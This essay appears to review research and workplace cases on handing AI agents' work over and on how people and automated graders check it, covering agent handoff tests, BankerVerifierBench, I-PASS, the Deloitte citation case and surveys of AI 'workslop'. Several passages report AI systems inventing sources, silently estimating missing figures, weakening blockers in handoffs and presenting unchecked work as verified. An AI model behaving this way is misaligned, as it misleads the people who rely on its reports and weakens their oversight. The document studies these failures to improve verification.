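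In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), Li, Maeda and colleagues compared a structured account of earlier work with an equally long extract from the end of the log. On 739 invented tasks, five of the six receiving models met more of the requirements on average with the structured account. The sixth, Kimi K2, met fewer on average but met every requirement in more tasks. All six did better still with the complete history, which fits the earlier suggestion that an AI receiver needs a shorter note than a person if it can read the whole log. But even with the complete history, the best model met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks.

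Telling a receiver that it is taking over is also not enough. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports only a modest gain in quality when researchers told a coding model that a different model had done the earlier work.

A handoff state should therefore cover what the receiver would otherwise have to rediscover. For the 40 supplier addresses, it could contain:

| Entry | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
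|---|---|---|
| Decisions already made | Keep each old address in the history field | Deleting the old addresses |
| Completed actions | 26 addresses saved | Entering the same changes again |
| Checks | 20 of the 26 compared with the letters | Assuming that someone had checked all 26 |
| Failed and unfinished work | Norwood Linen failed; 13 not started | Leaving out a supplier |
| Blockers still in force | Register read-only; payment terms need the finance manager's approval | Changing the terms without approval |
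| Next step and owner | The administrator restores access, then the agent resumes | Each waiting for the other |

The agent can take some of these entries from the log, but people may know things that no log contains. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined system records with workers' own reports for 13 partly completed tasks. They estimated that the combined reports would save a successor more searching than either source alone. The workers also included advice on strategy, which the records lacked. Bishop and colleagues did not test whether a successor finished the task faster or made fewer mistakes.

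### Evidence from hospital handoffs

Most of these agent tests use software tasks, and the receiver is usually another model. Hospitals have better evidence about handoffs between people. At the end of a shift, a doctor hands over patients who are still being treated, and a colleague who misses a pending test result or a likely complication can harm them.

I-PASS, a standard format for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada, and their 2014 study compared errors before and after. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) fell by 30%.

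This is stronger evidence than a rating of the notes, because the researchers measured what happened to patients. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same hospitals. The programme also standardised spoken handoffs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the written format alone.

Later studies have mostly found that handoffs improved, but the benefits for patients are less certain. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved, but they found no significant change in readmissions or the complications they compared. An exploratory audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine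 Unit*, found improvement in every part of the handoff. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites recent research that links standard handoffs to lasting gains in patient safety in a range of settings, but notes that more research is needed on experienced doctors.

The agent tests have no equivalent of the last element of I-PASS, in which the receiver restates the handoff so that the sender can correct a misunderstanding. A receiving agent could do this before it acts, for example by writing "I must not send the summary until security approves it." Software could then compare that sentence with the original blocker. This comparison might catch the kind of weakening that Sun and colleagues found, but an agent could restate a rule correctly and then break it.

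Hospitals also had trouble getting doctors to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A required progress field in an agent's escalation tool would be a similar change. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested whether it would produce better tickets or reduce mistakes by the people who receive them.

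## Tests of reviewers: do people and automated graders find the errors?

A required field can get an agent to report its progress, but the report only helps if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. The same is true of sources, logs and deviation records. Recent studies have tested this by giving people and automated graders work with known errors and counting how many they find.

### Comparing graders with bankers

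*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, which measures how often automated graders agree with human experts. It uses 24 of the 100 investment-banking tasks in BankerToolBench, with one AI-made product for each. Two practising bankers separately judged whether the finished files met each of the 2,464 rubric criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. In the final labels, the products met 66.3% of the criteria.

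A grader that always answered "met" would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues score graders by F1 on unmet criteria, which works like Ask-F1. Recall is the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as unmet, and precision is the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right.

Suppose a memo meets 8 of 12 criteria. A grader that always says "met" is right on 8 of the 12, or 67%, but its recall is zero and so is its F1. Another grader marks five criteria as unmet, three of them correctly. It is right on 9 of the 12, or 75%, with a recall of 3 out of 4 and a precision of 3 out of 5:

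F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The second grader is far more useful, which is obvious from F1 but barely visible in the accuracy figures.

### What a grader has to open

Some criteria concern things a reader can't see on the page. In extracted text or a screenshot, a cell containing the typed number 8.1 looks the same as a cell containing a formula that adds 0.5 to 7.6. To tell them apart, the grader has to open the spreadsheet. The grader also has to open it to check links between sheets, which can be tested by changing the purchase price on one sheet and seeing whether the earnings on another update.

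That test also shows why a grader needs read-only access to the original. If the grader changed the price in the agent's own file, it would judge the next criterion on altered work. Gandalf, the grader that Dücker and colleagues built, starts only after the agent finishes. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the agent's files or the data in the environment.

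The researchers compared Gandalf with three existing graders, all running on the model Gemini 3 Flash. They also used a private set of 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and booking appointments:

| Grader | What it examines | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks | Cost of grading the banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The trajectory only | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
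| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, in a planned series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | The files and tools, in any order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

On the banking tasks, extracted text worked nearly as well as the files. Archipelago's F1 was 0.852 and Gandalf's was 0.864, a difference that could be due to chance. Archipelago did much worse on the assistant tasks, probably because a file's text seldom shows whether a message was sent. The trajectory does show this, and AutoRubric came close to Gandalf on those tasks.

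Opening the files also helped less than one might expect with links between sheets, since a grader with access may still follow the wrong cell. Gandalf was wrong on 15.4% of the criteria that required tracing a value from one place to another, while AutoRubric, which never opened a file, was wrong on 14.1%.

The largest difference was in cost. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory to the model for every criterion, while Gandalf checks about half a rubric in one session. Gandalf cost less than the $14.36 spent to produce the 24 products. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.892 for $49.46, while Archipelago reached 0.765 for $144.64.

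RewardKit, another grader that opens files and chooses its own steps, did as well as Gandalf when both used GPT-5.4 Mini, and cost about a quarter less. This is reassuring because Handshake AI Research built both Gandalf and the test. Gandalf's F1 hardly changed when the researchers removed its written banking conventions and financial data tools. The approach the two graders share therefore seems to matter more than Gandalf's particular features, though nobody has tested the parts of that approach separately.

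Two graders with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. The bankers marked 831 criteria as unmet and 1,633 as met. On average, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash passed about 115 of the unmet criteria and failed about 111 of the met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it passed about 22 unmet criteria and failed about 266 met ones. A bank that wants to stop bad work from reaching clients would probably prefer the second version, even though its F1 is slightly lower (0.849). A grader's published score should include the number of unmet criteria it passed and the number of met criteria it failed.

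The products came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, which are well behind current models. Newer agents may make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes could be harder for a grader to find.

### Finding errors without a list

A rubric tells the grader where to look. A colleague who reviews a report usually has to find the errors without one.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The systems missed different errors, and together they found 93. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it.

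*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why omissions are hard to find in legal drafting. A reviewer can look up a case cited in a brief, but nothing in the brief points to a controlling case that the AI missed. The paper concludes that a reviewer can find such a case only by redoing the work. This conclusion is too strong for many office work products, because a count can expose some omissions, as it did with the missing temperature reading, though no such count exists for relevant court decisions.

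Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining several systems would also combine their false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of published AI papers, measured both false alarms and missed errors for one automated checker. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker flagged in 60 papers, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, it found only 60% of 90 inserted mistakes, so a clean report from such a checker is weak evidence that a paper has no errors.

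How much a reviewer finds also depends on how often it consults the sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts by another AI, some containing one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or the wrong company. The experimenter limited the number of figures it could look up:

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
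| 9 | 100% |

With only 25 faulty drafts at each level, the results for the middle levels are rough. But the model caught no errors by reading alone, however plausible the figures looked. With one lookup, it did about twice as well as it would have by choosing a figure to check at random.

The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking everything takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if more than 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600) of drafts contain an error. If a provenance note beside each figure cut a lookup to one minute, that threshold would fall to 1.5%.

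### A better deck or a different judge

Developers often have an AI judge score each new version of a system, then keep the changes that raise the score. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, asked how far they could trust this method when they built a system that writes presentations ("decks") for corporate bankers. In most of the eight rounds of development, Claude Opus graded 17 decks, each on a 100-point scale, and its criticisms guided many of the changes.

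Its average score rose from 63.3 in the first round to 76.8 in the fourth. Seven other judges, from several companies, also scored the seventh-round decks higher than the first-round ones. Across all eight judges, the increase from the first round to the seventh ranged from 5.6 to 13.9 points.

After the fourth round, no change in the average score exceeded 3.2 points, the rough threshold Gibert and colleagues use to distinguish a change from grading noise. They estimate that a single deck's score would have to change by about 8 points to stand out. When Opus graded identical decks twice, its average moved by 2.0 points in one round and 1.1 in another, and seven of the 34 repeated verdicts on whether a deck was ready to send flipped.

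Switching judges caused much larger shifts. On the seventh-round decks, average scores ranged from 75.5 with Claude Sonnet to 93.4 with Qwen3.8-27B. The choice of judge accounted for 59% of the variation in those scores, and the deck for only 14%. A developer who changed the judge between two rounds could easily mistake the difference for progress. Scores also shifted between two runs with Sonnet on the same fifth-round decks. In the first run, Sonnet gave an average of 86.8 and would have sent five decks to clients unchanged. Five days later, it gave an average of 73.8 and approved none. The researchers could not find the cause, since the settings, tools and model version may all have differed.

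### Do auditability criteria reward the look of evidence?

Someone could object that asking for evidence teaches agents to make their work look well sourced. An agent that earns points for traceable figures can add footnotes and source columns even if the sources don't support the figures.

The banking decks give a partial test. Their rubric awarded 20 of its 100 points for "consistency and auditability". The developers' system keeps a registry that records each number's value, unit, period and, where applicable, source or formula. Software rejects any number in the text that does not come from the registry. On this criterion, the system, which uses a 27-billion-parameter model, outscored that model writing directly from a short prompt by 19% of the available points, a larger gain than on any other criterion about content.

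Some evidence counts against the objection. The researchers also gave the model a longer prompt that included the rubric and told it to name missing data and reconcile figures across pages. If the judges had wanted only the look of evidence, a model that knew the rubric should have been able to supply it, but the system still led by 32% on this criterion. The comparison is imperfect because fewer judges took part and they saw the two kinds of deck side by side. In another test, the judges received only the text, without the slides or the template's telltale headings, and still preferred the system's version of all 17 decks to the short-prompt version. But the system's texts were more than twice as long, which could have impressed the judges by itself.

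A narrower version of the objection still holds. The judges saw the slides and their text, so they could check whether figures agreed between pages and whether sums added up. But they did not have the source annual reports, so a deck with an invented page reference could have earned the same credit as one with a real reference. No bankers rated the decks either, so nobody knows whether a professional would find the higher-scoring decks easier to audit.

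Criteria that compare figures with their sources avoid much of this problem and seem to be among the easier ones for an automated grader. On BankerVerifierBench, Gandalf was wrong on only 4.8% of the criteria for whether a figure matched the brief or the source data, its lowest error rate for any kind of check. A researcher could test the banking judges directly by replacing half the source notes with plausible wrong ones, supplying the annual reports, and seeing whether the auditability scores fall.

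### How many errors people catch

People can also be swayed by evidence that they don't read. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant sources, some with both and some with neither. People gave the right answer despite a wrong AI answer this often:

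| What came with the wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |

Sources helped people, but explanations made them do worse. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may click more. The figures are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong.

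Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation was contradictory like this, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. When an explanation includes the figures, an attentive reader can at least check the arithmetic.

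The form of the evidence also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a second AI.

The published averages imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong facts with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs, and only 41% with the explanation. Those with the paragraphs also rejected more of the correct facts, about 16%, compared with 9% for the full article and 2% for the explanation. This is why overall accuracy was similar in all three groups (81% to 86%), and why reporting only accuracy would have hidden the main result.

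The test was unfair to the explanations because the researchers had instructed the second AI to justify each answer, while telling participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. A more balanced explanation might do better. Still, the result fits an older argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations help people only when they make an answer easier to verify. Paragraphs from the source do that, although they may be too short for some questions. When a fact summarised several parts of an article, people judged it most accurately with the full text.

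Agent logs are harder to check than single facts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 technology workers each. In one task, a web-browsing agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

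The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant lines of the log. People judged 77% of results correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. A real product could have the same weakness.

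### How long checking takes

Well-chosen evidence saves time. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people took 46 seconds to judge a fact with the full article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts an answer relies on, cut checking time by nearly a quarter. With the interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who correctly identified a wrong result did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a small study with eight people, participants found out which files an agent had produced 74 seconds faster with a new log display. The study did not test whether they found more errors.

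Speed is a poor measure of how well someone checks work. The fastest group in the threatened-animals study missed the most errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to wrong answers that had no explanation increased the time people took from 53 seconds to 83, and people caught the most mistakes when they had sources but no explanation.

### What evidence does to trust

Evidence tends to make people more confident whether or not they are right. When the AI's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although fewer than a third of those final answers were right. People who accepted a wrong result rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the requirements interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. Some said they accepted the result because the agent's steps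 seemed reasonable.

One part of a product can also increase people's trust in another. In the threatened-animals study, people trusted the explanations no more than the paragraphs or the article. But those who received explanations rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who received the article.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested source and confidence labels in *When Should I Trust This?*, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine with 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed how people saw an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. An office reviewer may not find that out for months, if ever. In interviews for the same study, people disagreed about what an AI's confidence meant. One took high confidence as a sign that the AI had done the checking: "you double-checked,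 you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Getting reviewers to think, and the missing experiment

One way to reduce overreliance is to ask reviewers a question before they can approve the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people decide whether AI-written plans and drafts were ready to use. Before deciding, some people identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. People nevertheless rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a company that relied on its staff's preferences might choose the less effective question.

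For batch 118, the quality reviewer might have to name the assumption behind the 32-hour estimate before seeing a button to approve the agent's judgment. The draft already states this assumption, that the room's temperature changes slowly, but people can easily skim past it.

Few experiments have tested any of this on professional work. The studies that used writing tasks come closest, while the others used trivia, science news and everyday web searches. In most of these studies, participants had no professional responsibility for the result. An auditor who has to sign a file may click on more sources than someone paid a few dollars to answer quiz questions, or may be too busy to click on any.

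A better test would give practising accountants or lawyers finished products with planted errors, half with full provenance and half without. The errors should include wrong figures, missing items and citations to the wrong page. The experiment by Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate sources, so it could not show how people behave when a convincing citation leads to a page that does not support the claim.

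## Reports from workplaces

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report that contained convincing but false citations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it after reviewing the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers who miss their obligations can lose welfare payments.

### Two cases of invented sources

On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a welfare academic's complaints about the references in Deloitte's report. Fortune (2025) names the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. According to correspondence the department later released, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and she confirmed that neither exists. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to justify a point about modular system design. According to the complaint,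 the article actually argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The department also told Deloitte that three citations of a Federal Court case called Amato pointed to an unrelated migration case. Fortune also reports a fabricated quote from a court judgment.

The main thing missing, then, was source support. Anyone who looked up the Crawford books or the migration case would have noticed a problem, but only someone who read Carney's article would have noticed that it was misused.

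Provenance was missing too. The client department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The client department replied that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

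According to the department, the final payment depended on a report that met "professional quality standards", which is a vague acceptance criterion. A criterion such as "every cited work exists and supports the statement it is attached to" would have given someone a specific check to do before the department paid.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary and said that its findings and recommendations did not change. That may well be true if the findings came from Deloitte's analysis of the system. But if nobody had to reconsider a finding after its source turned out not to exist, the source probably wasn't evidence for it.

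In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a US court citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. When Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel imposed a $5,000 fine. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", but held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

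Here too, the work cited sources that do not exist. In court, though, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every case. Nobody had the job of checking the Deloitte report's sources, so finding the errors depended on an outside reader who knew the field.

### What workers report

Most bad work never reaches a journalist or a judge, so researchers survey the people who receive it. The best-known survey is Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues' *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Harvard Business Review, 2025). Workslop is AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance", a phrase quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

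The coaching company BetterUp ran the survey online with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025, questioning 1,150 full-time US desk workers. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* reports that 41% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to sort out. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of the workslop came from coworkers, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

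From respondents' salaries and time estimates, the researchers calculated that workslop costs $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop ($186 × 12 × 4,100 is about $9.1 million). If it applied to all 10,000, the total would be over $22 million.

All of these numbers depend on respondents' memories and their guesses about who wrote what. To count something as workslop, a respondent has to decide that AI produced it and that it was poor, so a careless memo written by a person could end up in the total. The survey also had no baseline. People spent time sorting out colleagues' bad memos before ChatGPT, so some of the two hours may not be new. BetterUp sells products meant to help companies get more from AI, so a second survey by somebody else would be useful.

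In a follow-up, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, blame management rather than the technology.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 of roughly 990 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, leaving them to verify claims, cut text down or redo the work. This figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, since others may have had it but written about something else.

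One respondent hated getting documents labelled as AI-generated with a request to verify them: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Such a label is honest, and it is a kind of handoff state because the receiver can see that nobody has checked the document, but it doesn't help them check it. A note such as "I checked the totals against the March ledger; I have not checked the two forecasts" would leave them much less to check.

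Workers also describe AI meeting notes that get task assignments wrong. A project lead quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) complained of software "leaving tasks unassigned when they were assigned" and turning passing remarks into tasks. Notes with these errors don't show who should act next. Some people skip meetings because they expect the software to record what was said, so fewer people can notice mistakes in the notes.

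Surveys of AI users give more positive results. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that frequent users say they now need less time for searching and writing. Most report no difference in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. Both kinds of survey could be accurate, because a sender who saves an hour on a memo may not know that three recipients each spent half an hour working out what it meant.

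### Twice as much code, with less human review

Company records don't rely on memory, but they can only show what somebody logged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

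At one company, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and they can't tell how much of it was also due to AI. They treat the gain as an upper bound for the industry because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

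Reviewers didn't keep up. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of pull requests without comment, both before and after. The record of a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the changes carefully or not at all.

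Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Here is how the share could stay flat while quality fell, with invented numbers:

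| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Faults that someone notices and reverts | 20 | 40 |
| Share reverted | 2% | 2% |

The fault rate doubles, but people notice a smaller fraction of the faults, which is plausible if fewer people read the code. Reverts also don't capture code that works today but is hard to maintain, or faults discovered a year later. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers at the company each wrote about 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without data from the company's issue tracker, nobody can tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

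The study also does not measure what information each pull request gave its reviewer, such as test results or a note of what the author had not checked. It would be useful to compare review times and later faults for changes with and without such notes, and the company presumably has the data.

### Epoch's staff tasks

Epoch AI's test falls between a benchmark and a workplace record, because Epoch AI both set the tasks and needs the work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models were each given about as much context as a new employee, plus their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

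The rubrics list what Epoch would expect from an employee, so a score of 100% is supposed to mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders scored 65%, well short of that. Hong and colleagues found that models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart.

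An average of 65% could mean that a model did 65% of tasks perfectly and failed the rest, in which case a manager could give it the tasks it does well. It could also mean that the model met 65% of the criteria on every task, and then there might be no task to give it. Epoch's results are closer to the second case, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. How much work remains depends on which criteria the model missed. A designer can fix a wrong font in a minute, but a badly designed experiment has to be run again. Outside a test, the recipient has no marked rubric, so someone first has to find out what is wrong.

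The 65% may also make the models look slightly worse at Epoch's work than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test hard, but the average then covers only the remaining work.

Deliverables in paid freelance work fail for some of the same reasons. In Scale AI's analysis of failed projects on the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as missing source files and empty directories. Many projects had more than one fault.

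### Where workplaces and experiments agree

The Deloitte footnotes contain the kind of error one would expect from measurements of citation accuracy, with references that look right but turn out to be wrong when somebody reads the source. The meeting notes, like the escalation tickets that left out the agent's progress, are tidy but lack what the recipient needs to continue the work.

An experiment also suggests why silent approvals might be risky. *Counting the Bandages* told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. The misled reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft, but the experiment counted each missed error as 10 hours lost later, which averaged 135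 minutes per draft. People at a company where AI code has caused no obvious trouble could also start approving work without checking it, although He and colleagues have no data on what the silent approvers believed.

The flat revert rate is harder to reconcile with the experiments, in which agents often broke rules and bankers found no deliverable ready to send. This may be partly because those agents worked alone, while the company's developers directed the AI, chose what to submit and could run tests on it. Code is also easier to test automatically than a slide deck. Or the merged changes may have faults that nobody has found yet. To find out, someone would have to examine a random sample of them closely.

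### Why publicised failures can't give a failure rate

Newspaper stories about invented sources in AI-assisted consulting reports don't show how common the problem is, because nobody publishes the number of such reports delivered. If newspapers found ten cases in a year, the rate would be at least 1% if firms had delivered 1,000 reports, but could be as low as 0.01% if they had delivered 100,000. Ten would also be an undercount, because it would include only reports that somebody outside could read, checked and complained about. A confidential memo with the same footnotes would never be counted. Lists of court rulings on invented citations have the same limitation, though opposing lawyers probably catch a larger share.

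A firm that wants to know its own error rate has to audit work it has no reason to suspect. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for when to stop reviewing a kind of task. The firm divides 3 by the error rate below which review isn't worthwhile, and can stop after that many audits in a row without an error. If the true error rate were at that threshold, the chance of so many clean audits would be about 5%. At the experiment's threshold of 4.5%, the firm would need 67 clean audits in a row.
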